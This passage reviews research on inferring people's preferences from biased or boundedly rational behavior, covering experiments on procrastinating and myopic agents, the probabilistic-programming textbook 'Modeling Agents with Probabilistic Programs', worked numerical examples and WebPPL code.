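In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three visits described earlier, two to a donut store and one to the cafe by the long route, and judged which place the character preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe (95% confidence interval ±7 points) and compare this with the model's probability of 0.59.

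That interval looks too narrow. If each participant gave one answer, donut store or cafe, then 54% means 27 people out of 50. The standard error of such a proportion is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07

The ±7 points is one standard error. A 95% interval would be about ±14 points, or from 40% to 68%, which includes 50%. If all the participants had chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that 27 or more picked the cafe. A 95% margin of ±7 points would need nearly 200 people.

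The paper does not say how participants answered. The ±7 could be correct if they rated their confidence on a scale and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points. But the paper refers to "the majority of subjects" and to the percentage who inferred a preference, which sounds more like a count of how many participants chose each answer.

Even with the wider interval, the result counts against the idea that everyone takes the most frequent choice to be the preferred one. If they did, nearly all 50 participants would have answered "donut store", and about half did not. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman draw this conclusion too, and it is safer than the claim that a majority favored the cafe. Guessing would also produce an even split, though. The best reason to think participants were not guessing is that people in the first experiment explained the same detour as avoiding temptation.

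The 54% and 59% figures measure different things, so their closeness means less than it seems to. The first is the share of participants who named the cafe, and the second is a single observer's degree of confidence in it. If all 50 participants had been 59% sure of the cafe and had named the likelier answer, the result would have been 100%. The figures should match only if people answer in proportion to their confidence, so that someone who is 59% sure says "cafe" 59% of the time.

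### Human judgment as a standard

A model that matches the judges' inferences captures how people interpret each other, but people may interpret each other wrongly. Larger samples would not solve this problem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman themselves wanted a better standard.

One improvement is to give the character a definite goal and reward judges for finding it. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues did this with characters who make mistakes in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021). They paid judges more the more probability they gave to the true goal. Their model allows for three kinds of mistake: the character may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only part of the way ahead, or carry out an action it did not intend.

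In one puzzle, a character in a maze wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works once. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first door toward the red gem when it should have collected two more keys first, and gets stuck at the second door. Participants named the red gem as its goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew that the character could no longer reach it. A model that assumed softmax choice instead gave less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem still within reach without a key. In the noodle shop example too, a failed attempt can reveal a goal that the agent would seem not to have if we assumed it acted efficiently.

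For the maze task, Alanqary and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between their full model's inferences and the judgments of 18 people. In a second task, where a character stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the correlation was 0.89 with 27 people. When the character built "cwoer", participants recognized "cower" at once, but the softmax model did not clearly favor "cower" over "power" until the last step.

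These correlations are limited as evidence because the researchers adjusted each model's parameters separately for every animation to agree with the participants as closely as possible. They did the same for the simpler models, so the models can still be compared, but the full model had more parameters to adjust. The full model also wasn't the best in every case. In the maze, models that allowed only for mistaken actions did slightly better on exactly those mistakes, and in the word task the softmax model did well on planning errors that took only one or two moves to undo. A richer model of error seems to help mainly when the mistake is large or lasting.

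Participants in these experiments readily saw other people's mistakes, but other evidence suggests that people usually expect too few of them. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) mainly tested language models, but their comparison used two large sets of human data. In the first, people chose between gambles, and across 9,831 problems their choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

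The second comes from an experiment on inference. Participants saw 47 choices between sets of candies and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Taking that candy over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of an observer who applies Bayes' rule and assumes that the chooser is rational apart from some noise. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the highest correlation was still 0.93. Liu and colleagues conclude that people expect others to be more rational than they are.

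The contrast is imperfect because gambling and choosing candy are different tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to predict others' gambles, but they cite a 2006 study that did. It found that people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves.

This is consistent with the experiments with Alice and Beth. Nothing in a single choice of candy suggests temptation or ignorance, so it is reasonable to assume the choice is rational. Alice's route makes no sense under that assumption, so people look for another explanation. The difficulty arises when a bias doesn't show in behavior this way. The smoker in the first section smokes every day and does nothing like Alice's detour that would suggest a bias. Onlookers who expect people to be rational may well conclude that he likes smoking, and a model that assumes rationality would infer the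 same. Testing that model against human judges would then count its mistake as a correct answer.

Replacing the judges with a language model would probably not help. In the candy task, GPT-4o's rankings after step-by-step reasoning had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. These tests date from spring 2024, and newer systems may do better. But *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an even simpler error by ChatGPT-4o. People had chosen 28 units of a currency called Tenits over 26 of another called Tanas. The larger amount is enough to explain this choice, yet in every case the model concluded that people preferred Tenits as such.

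### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

Inferences could also be judged by whether they help the person. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* with a different kind of false belief. Their users are mistaken about what their own actions will do, rather than about which shop is open. For example, a driver who misjudges how a car will behave on ice may crash even though their actions are sensible given what they believe.

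The method has two stages. In the first, the user performs tasks whose goals the observer already knows, and the program looks for the imagined physics that would make the user's actions nearly optimal. In the second, the program uses that imagined physics to infer what the user wants in a new task. The first stage needs tasks with several different goals, so that the same imagined physics has to explain the user's behavior toward each one. With only one task, any behavior could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

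Reddy and colleagues tested the second stage on simulated users in a grid world. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards when it assumed that the users understood the real physics, but it recovered accurate ones when it used the learned beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. In the noodle shop example, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman also infer beliefs and utilities together, from a single walk. If Carl had first gone on errands whose purpose the observer knew, the observer would have learned from his choice of roads which shops he thought were open.

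Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as if they underestimated gravity, and the program inferred that they were imagining a slower game than the real one. It then assisted them by estimating, at each moment, where the player expected a command to take the craft, and choosing the command that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

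This is a better kind of test because no onlooker had to judge what these players believed. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier for anyone to land, so the test isn't conclusive. The study showed that inferred beliefs can help people achieve their goals, but the players' goal was already known from the rules of the game. Only the simulations tested whether inferred beliefs help a program work out what people's goals are.

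### When not knowing reveals more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer, although it has only made them harder to infer in the cases so far. In one of their examples, an official decides whether to quarantine a traveler who may have a dangerous disease. We would learn nothing about the official from the decision if a perfectly accurate test were negative, because nobody would order a quarantine. But if the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

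The analysis covers a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the patient is having a heart attack with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it. The best policy is to treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment has c = 0.1 and treats everyone with a risk of 10% or more.

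An observer can therefore find c by looking for the level of risk at which the doctor starts to treat. The number of decisions needed is inversely proportional to the error the observer will accept, so halving the error takes about twice as many decisions. The number also depends on how often close cases come up. If q is always 0 or 1, every doctor makes the same decisions whatever their c, and the observer can't learn c from any amount of data.

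Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some doctors who decide badly, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. Under certain technical conditions, the observer can still find c without knowing which information the doctor ignores. The number of decisions that guarantees a given accuracy then grows much faster, increasing about fourfold each time the error is halved.

Carl's walk works the same way. He takes the long road when he thinks the probability that the shop is open is greater than 1/(N − 18), where N is how much noodles are worth to him. If he switches roads at a probability of 25%, N must be 22. If he always knew whether the shop was open, he would take the long road every day it was open for any N above 19, so an observer could not tell whether N was 20 or 200.

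This method requires the observer to know what Carl believes each day. Laidlaw and Russell likewise assume, in the doctor example, that the observer knows the risk implied by each patient's records, though they admit this is rarely true in practice. In the noodle-shop case, the observer has to infer Carl's belief as well as his preferences. The same detour could come from a Carl who is 90% sure the shop is open and values noodles at 20, or from one who thinks it is probably closed but values them at 30.

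## The procrastinator and the short-sighted planner

Alice, Beth and Carl all act on what they want, even if they make mistakes. But people also put off tasks they care about, and stay with a familiar option without trying one they might like better. To an observer, both habits look like a lack of interest. Evans and colleagues studied them in their 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, and the textbook covers them again in a chapter called *Joint inference of biases and preferences I*. The chapter includes its code and priors, so a reader can check most of its results by hand.

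### Why a Naive agent works on the last day

Suppose a task takes an effort of 1 and brings a reward of 2.2 one day later. Each day of waiting costs 0.1, and there is a deadline. (These numbers are an illustration.) The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and makes no random errors. Seen from today, its options are worth:

- Work today: −1 + 2.2/2 = 0.10
- Work tomorrow: −0.1 − 1/2 + 2.2/3 ≈ 0.13
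- Work the day after tomorrow: −0.1 − 0.05 − 1/3 + 2.2/4 ≈ 0.07

A Naive agent therefore plans to work tomorrow. The next day it repeats the calculation and puts the work off again. On the last possible day the only alternative is to get nothing, so it works for 0.10. An agent that doesn't discount gets 1.2 from working today and 1.1 from working tomorrow, so it starts at once.

If the ninth day is the last chance, the Naive agent has lost 0.8 by waiting and ends up with 0.4 instead of the 1.2 it could have had. With a deadline of 100 days, it would lose almost 10 by waiting and gain a reward of 2.2. It would still do the work on the last day, because what it has already lost doesn't affect that day's choice.

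An observer who knows that k is 1 can narrow down the reward. It must be above 2, or the agent would not have worked even on the last day, and below 2.4, or it would have worked on the first. For other values of k, the reward R must satisfy

1 + k < R < (0.9k − 0.1)(1 + 2k)/k

| Discount rate k | Rewards that lead to last-minute work |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 2 to 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 to 4.25 |
| 4 | 5 to about 7.9 |

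Last-minute work could therefore come from a fairly impatient agent with a modest reward, or from a very impatient agent with a large one. It can't come from a mildly impatient agent, at least with these costs.

### Two observers and a ten-day deadline

In the textbook's version, the agent has ten days. It waits for eight, works on the ninth and collects the reward on the tenth. Two observers revise their estimates after each day. Both know that working reduces the agent's utility by 1 and that each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the eventual reward. Neither knows the reward or the noise parameter α. The reward is equally likely to be 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, and α ranges from 0.1 (nearly random choices) to 1,000 (nearly perfect choices). The first observer assumes that the agent doesn't discount. The second considers discount rates of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 equally likely, and assumes that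 an agent who discounts is Naive.

The first observer treats each wait as evidence that the task isn't worth doing. Calculated from these priors, its probability that the reward is only 0.5 rises from 12.5% to about 40% after one wait, 59% after two, 87% after four and more than 99% after eight. In the textbook, this observer then gives a probability of just 0.005 that the agent will do the work on the ninth day, which is more certainty than most people would have about a colleague who hadn't started a report yet.

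The second observer puts the probability at about 0.2, which can be explained by counting agents. Eight rewards and five discount rates make 40 possible agents. Without random errors, 16 of them would wait for eight days in a row, and four of those 16 would work on the ninth: the one with k = 2 and a reward of 4, and those with k = 4 and a reward of 6, 7 or 8. This gives 25%, which noise lowers to roughly the published figure. The other 12 agents either don't want the reward enough or are too impatient to work for it even at the last minute. The prediction depends heavily on which discount rates the observer considers. Without k = 4 in the prior, only one of the eight remaining agents would work on the ninth day.

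When the agent does work, the observers must explain why. In the table, the second observer's estimates of the reward and k don't account for noise. Including noise would spread the first change over several days.

| What the agent has done | Observer who assumes no discounting | Observer who allows for discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Average reward 4.4 | Average reward 4.4, average k 1.5 |
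| Waited one day | About 40% sure the reward is below the cost | Average reward 3.0, average k 2.7 |
| Waited eight days | Over 99% sure; chance of work tomorrow 0.005 | Same estimates; chance of work tomorrow about 0.2 |
| Worked on the ninth day | Agent is extremely noisy; reward well above the cost | Average reward 6.3, average k 3.5; noise hardly changes |

The first observer has to revise its estimates of both the reward and the noise. Even at α = 10, an agent that wants the reward and doesn't discount has at most a 27% chance of waiting on any given day, and less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of waiting eight days in a row. Only the noisiest agents remain plausible. But the choices of an almost random agent reveal little about what it wants, so the observer's estimate of the reward mostly returns to the prior average of 4.4. The observer does suddenly infer that the reward far exceeds the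 cost, as the textbook says, but it has learned very little about how large the reward is.

By the end, the two observers' estimates of the reward are not very far apart, but they disagree more about what the agent will do next. Given a similar task, the first observer would expect the agent to start on the first day with a probability of about one half, while the second would expect another long delay. The agent's work on the ninth day also favors the second observer's model by about 40 to 1, since its probability was 0.2 under that model and 0.005 under the first. A program that considered both models would therefore have good reason to switch to the second, but only after the agent had acted.

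### A promise to comment on a friend's paper

In the textbook's example, the agent shows no sign of wanting the reward until the ninth day. In the earlier workshop paper, Evans and colleagues used an example in which the agent reveals an intention but never carries it out. The agent's friend will submit a paper in eight days, and the agent can promise to comment on it. Commenting is tedious and lowers the agent's utility by 1, once. After that, the agent gains R for every day left until the submission, because early comments help more. Each day on which it has promised but not delivered lowers its utility by a tiny amount, ε. The agent promises at once and then does nothing for the remaining seven days.

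An agent that plans consistently and makes no errors would never do this, because it would avoid the cost of promising if it didn't mean to write the comments. So an observer who assumes consistency infers that the agent cares little about helping and that its choices are very noisy. An observer who allows for Naive discounting also infers a low value for R, but not as low, since impatience can explain part of the failure.

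If ε is small enough to ignore, a consistent agent that promises today and comments tomorrow collects R on six days, so it will help whenever R is above 1/6, or about 0.17. A Naive agent with k = 1 promises at once only if R is above 0.5. Below that, it either puts off the promise too or doesn't want to make one. Once it has promised, putting the work off for a day halves the apparent cost from 1 to 0.5 and loses a day's benefit that it values at R/2, so it keeps putting the work off if R is below 1. Someone who breaks such a promise may therefore value helping at up to six times the level at which a consistent person would have written the comments.

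This inference depends on the promise. Without it, the seven idle days would fit someone who never cared about the paper at all.

### Planning a few steps ahead

A procrastinator thinks about the whole future but weights it badly. People may also fail to look far enough ahead, because the number of possible futures grows too quickly for anyone to consider them all. The textbook models this with two kinds of Myopic agent, which plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

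A reward-myopic agent acts as if everything will end after C steps. With C = 5, it first chooses what is best up to step 5, then at the next step what is best up to step 6. This takes much less computation than planning to the end, and it works well when good short-term choices lead to good long-term results. It fails on a mountain that gets more exhausting all the way up, because the agent doesn't count the view from the summit until it is almost there. The Naive discounter also replans at every step and mispredicts its later choices, but it gives some weight even to rewards more than C steps away.

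An update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes it will stop learning after C steps. It actually keeps learning, so it too is wrong about its future self. It does well when it can test any unknown option in a single step, and according to the textbook, it also matches how people behave in simple experiments of that kind. It does badly when information takes several steps to reach.

In the textbook's example, someone is looking for dinner in a foreign city without a phone. They know restaurant A has a quality of 3. Two other restaurants are a few blocks away, one with a quality of 5 and one with 0, but they can only tell which is which by walking there and seeing how busy each one is. A good planner walks over, looks, and eats at the better one. An update-myopic agent with a short cutoff assumes it would have to choose between the two without looking, for an average of 2.5, so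 it goes to A or to another unknown restaurant closer by. If it stops at A, an observer who assumes good planning will conclude that the agent likes A almost as much as the best restaurant in the area.

The textbook also lists forgetting among the limits on human planning, but its agents have perfect memories. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models an agent whose memory decays as it finds its way around. The paper's method used fewer than 100 steps of behavior to accurately recover how quickly the agent forgot. The observer knows how the environment works, and the results come from simulations, so it is too early to say how well the method would work on people.

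### One description for all the agents

To cover the short-sighted planners, the textbook describes an agent by six quantities, one more than in the 2016 paper:

θ = (U, α, b₀, k, ν, C)

The new quantity is the planning cutoff C, a whole number from 1 to infinity. The others are the utility function U, the noise level α, the starting belief b₀, the discount rate k, and ν, which marks the agent as Naive or Sophisticated.

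With k = 0 and C infinite, this is the consistent agent that most earlier methods assumed. For simplicity, C stands for either the reward cutoff or the learning cutoff, but the textbook notes that an observer could infer both. The observer updates on states, observations and actions together:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × product over all steps i of P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C)

Here sᵢ is the state at step i, aᵢ is the action, and bᵢ is what an agent with starting belief b₀ would believe by then. The formula has no delay term because a real action always has a delay of zero.

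### The agent that never tries the champagne

The textbook tests the planning cutoff on a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options and learns about an option only by trying it. One option always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks the probability of champagne is 0.3. Champagne is worth 20 to the agent, and getting nothing is worth 0. The observer knows all this, sees the agent take the chocolate, and wants to infer how much the agent likes it.

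If chocolate is worth c and there are T choices left, taking it every time yields cT. Trying the other option once gives a 30% chance of champagne for all T choices and a 70% chance of going back to chocolate for the remaining T − 1. Trying it is better when

c < 6T/(0.3T + 0.7)

This threshold rises with T, because a discovery is worth more when there is more time to use it. An observer that assumes the agent plans well therefore infers a stronger preference for chocolate when the agent has more time left. A second observer allows for reward-myopic agents. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to a cutoff of 1, 0.2 to a cutoff of 2, and 0.1 to each of the cutoffs 3, 4, 6 and 10.

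The code describes chocolate's value with a prior that averages 10.2. The estimates below follow from its priors if the agent makes no random errors:

| Choices left | A good planner takes chocolate only if it is worth more than | Estimate assuming good planning | Estimate allowing for myopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 15.0 |

These numbers match the textbook's description of its graphs, where the two observers move further apart as the time horizon grows. The second observer instead explains the agent's behavior by a shorter cutoff, and its average estimate of C falls from 2.9 with two choices left to 2.3 with nine.

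Suppose chocolate's true value is 8 and the agent's cutoff is 1. The agent compares a certain 8 with an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and takes the chocolate nine times, for a total of 72. Trying the other option first would have brought 98.8 on average. The first observer estimates chocolate's value at 19 and would see nothing wrong with the agent's choices. The second estimates 15, which is closer but still almost double the true value. Allowing for myopia keeps the error from growing with the horizon, but a single choice contains too little information to correct it. Offering the agent a choice between chocolate and a certain prize worth 12 would reveal much more, since that choice involves no planning.

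According to the textbook, an agent may also avoid an unknown option because it expects little from it. In this example, the observer knows the agent's expectations and can rule this explanation out. A good planner with nine choices left would have stayed with any chocolate worth more than 10 if it had thought champagne only 10% likely.

Impatience can have the same effect. The textbook leaves it as an exercise to replace the Myopic agent with a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose a Naive one has k = 1, nine choices left and chocolate worth 10. It values trying the unknown option, champagne, at 29.8 if it does so now and 30.3 if it waits until next time, and it values never trying it at 28.3. So it takes the chocolate and plans to experiment next time, then repeats this until too little time is left for experimenting to be worthwhile. It puts off the champagne just as the other agent put off its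 work. The same run of chocolates could come from this agent, from a Myopic one, or from a good planner who loves chocolate.

### How large the errors can get

According to Kumar's summary, the workshop paper shows that methods which assume optimal behavior make mistakes in such everyday situations, and that these mistakes "can get arbitrarily bad." The examples support the second claim only if some quantity in them can grow without limit.

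For the procrastinator, the size of the error depends on the discount rate. An observer who sees eight waits, and assumes no noise and no discounting, concludes that the reward is below 1. In the first illustration, where k = 1, the true reward could be as high as 2.4, which is 1.4 above that limit. With k = 20, it could be almost 37. But an agent with k = 20 values a reward tomorrow at less than 5% of the same reward today, and few people are that impatient about work due next week.

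In the bandit problem, an agent with a cutoff of 1 gives up on a 1% chance of a prize worth 2,000 if its usual option is worth a little more than 20. With 1,000 choices left, a good planner would pass up that chance only if the usual option were worth more than about 1,800. The observer could therefore overestimate the usual option's value by a factor of about 90. A larger, less likely prize would make the error even larger.

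Evans and colleagues give another example, which doesn't require an extreme bias. John can climb a tall peak or a short one. The tall one has a better view but carries a small risk of disaster. John knows the risk, but he estimates how good each climb would be by imagining a few outcomes at random, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. If none of those outcomes is a disaster, he plans as if there were no risk.

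Suppose the short peak is worth 10 and a disaster is worth −1,000. John imagines ten outcomes and then climbs the tall peak.

| Risk of disaster | Value of the tall peak if John weighs the risk correctly | Chance that he imagines no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | more than 11 | 99% |
| 1% | more than 20 | 90% |
| 10% | more than 122 | 35% |

If he imagines no disaster, he will climb the tall peak as long as it is worth more than 10. An observer who assumes he weighed the risk correctly must infer that he loves the view more when the climb is more dangerous. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the value in the 1% row would be 111 instead of 20. In real life a disaster can easily be that much worse than a dull view, so this seems the most worrying of the examples.

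An observer's priors also limit the error. In the textbook's code, no reward can exceed 8 and chocolate can't be worth more than 25. Evans and colleagues likewise gave a low prior probability to the idea that John values the tall peak about as much as he fears a disaster. An observer with such priors will eventually attribute the behavior to noise instead of inferring an extreme preference, as the first observer did with the last-minute worker. This keeps the estimated preference plausible but makes predictions of the agent's behavior worse.

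"Arbitrarily bad" thus describes the worst case someone could construct. The typical size of the error depends on how impatient people are and how far ahead they plan. Neither the workshop paper nor the textbook chapter measures this, because all their agents are simulated.

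## The online textbook and its software

The two papers had space to describe the models only briefly and to show almost none of the code. The online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, covers both at greater length. Kumar reports two motives for writing it. The first was to reach people who knew some mathematics and programming but had never studied machine learning. The authors had anecdotal evidence that such material draws people into AI safety, as blog posts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done. The second was to explain the method in detail to specialists and give them an open-source library of agents to reuse.

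Evans led the writing. Filan wrote much of it as a research assistant, and Salvatier, a professional software engineer, worked on the library, especially its graphics. FHI, Evans's institute in Oxford, announced that Alexander Tamas had given a grant for the book in addition to the Future of Life Institute's grant.

### The order of the chapters

The book first introduces WebPPL, the programming language used in all its examples. It then builds agents in order of difficulty, from Tom, who makes a single choice of restaurant, to agents for MDPs, POMDPs and reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to discover how its environment works. After that, it turns to inferring what an agent wants. The next chapters cover temptation, procrastination and short-sighted planning. The book ends with a chapter on several agents who reason about each other and a guide to the library.

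Readers can edit and run the code in their browser, and most exercises involve changing it. One is done with pen and paper instead. A Naive and a Sophisticated agent walk to different restaurants, and the reader must find a single set of utilities and a single discount rate that explain both walks.

The early chapters also prepare the reader for inference. In one, a hiker wants to reach the better of two peaks, and the short route runs above a steep hill. She takes it when the ground is dry, but goes the long way if each step carries a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Softmax noise in her choices affects her route much less, because a softmax agent rarely makes a mistake that would greatly reduce its utility. An observer who sees her take the long route therefore learns something about the path, or her beliefs about it, but little about the noise parameter α.

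### Choosing an action by inference

A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, and an inference procedure works out how probable each result is. In the *Introduction* to *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2014) explain that they built WebPPL by adding random choices to a restricted part of JavaScript so that it would work easily with web tools. The restrictions rule out ordinary loops, so WebPPL programs repeat calculations through functions that call themselves or each other.

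One example in the textbook flips three coins and keeps only the outcomes with exactly two heads. Three of the eight equally likely outcomes qualify, and the first coin lands heads in two of those three. The `Infer` command therefore gives a probability of 2/3 that the first coin landed heads.

The same procedure can make a decision. Suppose Tom cares only about eating pizza, which the Italian restaurant serves and the French one doesn't. The program draws a restaurant at random, keeps only the runs that end in pizza, and infers that Tom went to the Italian restaurant. It treats the outcome he wants as already observed and infers which action led to it. Researchers call this planning as inference.

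Discarding runs in this way goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain. In Tom's earlier choice, a spectacular meal was four times as likely at the Italian restaurant as at the French one. A program that kept only the runs with a spectacular meal would pick the Italian restaurant 80% of the time, although the French one has the higher expected utility. The textbook therefore uses `factor`, which changes the weight of a run without discarding it. The command `factor(x)` adds x to the logarithm of the run's probability, so it multiplies the probability by eˣ. Tom's program now has three steps:

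1. Draw one of the two restaurants at random.
2. Calculate its expected utility and pass α times that number to `factor`. With α = 1, the Italian restaurant gets a weight of e^3.2 ≈ 24.5 and the French one e^5.3 ≈ 200.3.
3. Return the restaurant. `Infer` rescales the weights so that they sum to one, which gives 11% and 89%.

These are the softmax probabilities from the first section. The program produces them by drawing the options evenly and weighting them by `factor`, without an explicit softmax formula.

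### Two functions that call each other

In a chain of choices, the function that scores actions has to call the function that chooses them, and the other way round. The following code condenses the versions in the 2016 paper and the textbook:

```
var act = function(state, delay) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var option = uniformDraw(actions);
    factor(alpha * expectedUtility(state, option, delay));
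    return option;
  }});
};

var expectedUtility = function(state, option, delay) {
  var now = utility(state, option) / (1 + k * delay);
  if (isLastStep(state)) {
    return now;
  } else {
    var imaginedDelay = naive ? delay + 1 : 0;
    return now + expectation(Infer({ model() {
      var next = transition(state, option);
      var nextOption = sample(act(next, imaginedDelay));
      return expectedUtility(next, nextOption, delay + 1);
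    }}));
  }
};
```

The first function, `act`, repeats the three steps of Tom's program. The second, `expectedUtility`, discounts the immediate utility and adds the average value of what may follow. To find that average, it calls `act` to predict the agent's next choice, and `act` in turn calls `expectedUtility` one step further ahead, until the last step.

The Naive and Sophisticated agents differ only in `imaginedDelay`, the second argument in the call to `act`. It is `delay + 1` for the Naive agent and 0 for the Sophisticated one, as in the formulas behind Alice's and Beth's walks.

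The textbook also uses the delay for the update-myopic agent. There, the delay determines when the imagined future self stops learning, but it does not affect the value of rewards.

A program can also call `act` to predict another agent's choice. In the textbook's chapter on several agents, Alice and Bob want to meet in one of two bars but have lost their phones. If they ignored each other, each would go to the popular bar with a probability of 55%. Alice's program keeps only the runs in which she and Bob choose the same bar, and Bob's program does the same. Both also account for what the other expects, so every further round of reasoning multiplies the odds on the popular bar by 55/45, or about 1.22. At the depth the textbook uses, where each of them appears ten times in the calculation, Alice goes to the popular bar about 98% of the time.

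### From the agent to the observer

To infer preferences, the textbook puts the agent's program inside a second program, which represents the observer. In outline:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var person = {
    reward: uniformDraw(possibleRewards),
    k: uniformDraw(possibleDiscountRates),
    alpha: uniformDraw(possibleNoiseLevels)
  };
  var agent = makeAgent(person);
  map(function(step) {
    observe(agent.act(step.state, 0), step.action);
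  }, history);
  return person;
}});
```

The program draws a possible person from the prior and builds an agent to model that person. For each step in the record, `observe` multiplies the run's weight by the probability that the agent would have done what the real person did. `Infer` then returns the posterior over people. The agent's planning is also an inference, nested inside the one the observer uses to explain the person's actions.

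The observer can use the same run to predict the agent's behavior. In the procrastination example, the textbook's program also returns a simulated choice on the last possible day. The observer's forecast is the posterior-weighted share of these choices that are "work".

A program would find the range of utilities that explains Alice's walk by trying values and weighing the results, without the algebra used earlier. Someone who suspects a different bias can rewrite the agent's program without changing the observer's, which is the advantage that Evans and colleagues claim for this way of writing models. The advantage is real for small problems, but larger ones require a great deal of computation in place of the algebra.

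### What exact inference costs

Planning takes a lot of computation even for one agent. The textbook illustrates this with an agent on a line of whole numbers, who can step left, step right or stay put and gets a reward for being at 3. The program above considers three actions, then three more after each of those, and repeats much of the calculation. For example, the agent can be back at its starting point after two steps by staying put twice, going left and then right, or going right and then left. The program plans the rest of the journey from scratch for each of these routes.

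Dynamic programming removes the repetition by storing each result and looking it up the next time. In WebPPL, the programmer wraps the two functions in a command called `dp.cache`. Counting the calls to `expectedUtility` that choosing a first step requires shows how much this saves:

| Steps to plan | Calculations without storage | Calculations with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 777 | 48 |
| 7 | 167,961 | 147 |
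| 10 | 36,279,705 | 300 |

Each extra step multiplies the work by about six unless the program stores the results it has already computed, in which case the work grows only with the number of different situations the agent could be in.

Storing values helps less with a time-inconsistent agent, which values the same day's options differently depending on how far away that day is. The program must store a value for each combination of day and delay. In the textbook's procrastination problem, the agent decides on each of nine days whether to work. A consistent agent needs plans for nine situations, while a hyperbolic discounter needs plans for 45 if the observer follows it to the end.

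Uncertainty is a bigger problem because an agent in a POMDP plans for every belief it might come to hold, and the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of observations. According to the textbook, many POMDPs can be described in a few lines but are too hard to solve exactly, with or without dynamic programming. Short-sighted agents take less computation to simulate. The textbook compares the running times of an update-myopic agent and an optimal agent on bandit problems of two to eight trials. Even on these short problems, the myopic agent's running time grows more slowly.

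Storing results helps least with the observer's task, which is to consider many possible agents. In the 2016 paper, the observer goes through every agent on the grid, a method called exact enumeration. Ten values for each of five parameters give 10⁵ = 100,000 agents, each with its own planning problem. Changing the utilities, the discount rate or α changes the value of almost every action, so results stored for one agent can't be reused for the next.

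If solving one agent's problem takes a hundredth of a second, 100,000 agents take about 17 minutes, and adding a sixth parameter with ten values raises this to nearly three hours. A model of the choice between the donut store, the cafe and the noodle shop could have nine parameters: an immediate and a delayed utility for each place, a belief about the noodle shop, a discount rate and a noise level. With ten values for each parameter, analyzing a single lunch choice would mean solving the problems of a billion agents, which would take almost four months. The agents' problems are independent, so many processors could share the work, but the total amount of computation would stay the same.

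The textbook's examples avoid this by being very small. Its procrastination program covers 200 agents, and its program for inferring how much someone likes chocolate covers 126.

Enumeration also gives an exact posterior only over the agents on the grid, and because the grid is coarse, the real person may fall between them. For example, the procrastination program allows discount rates of 2 and 4 but none in between, so it can only represent someone with a rate of 3 using those two values. Halving the grid spacing in five dimensions would multiply the number of agents by about 32.

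According to a footnote in the textbook, a softmax agent's choice probabilities change smoothly with its utilities, so inference methods can adjust the utilities step by step toward a better fit instead of trying every value. The textbook was meant to have a separate chapter on inference techniques, but two of that chapter's pages, on dynamic programming and on techniques from reinforcement learning, date from March 2016 and contain little more than their titles.

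### The book in teaching

In 2016, Kumar reported that Stuhlmüller would use the textbook and the library to teach DARPA's summer school in probabilistic programming that August. The PPAML Summer School, named after the DARPA program that ran it, took place in Portland, Oregon, from July 25 to August 5, according to its repository. It covered WebPPL and another probabilistic language, Anglican. The school's course notes on WebPPL, in probmods' *Introduction*, link to the textbook's language chapter as a resource.

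Other teachers have since recommended the book. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT lists it as further material on its resource page *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, and the University of Waterloo lists it on the *Resources* page for a winter 2021 course. The chapters are also in the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of AI alignment texts maintained by volunteers at StampyAI. These listings don't show how many people worked through the book or whether it drew any of them into AI safety, as the authors had hoped.

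### The state of the software

The agent library is a WebPPL package called webppl-agents. It provides ready-made MDP and POMDP agents, grid worlds and bandit problems for them to act in, and a function that draws their routes. A user can turn a Naive agent into a Sophisticated one by changing one setting.

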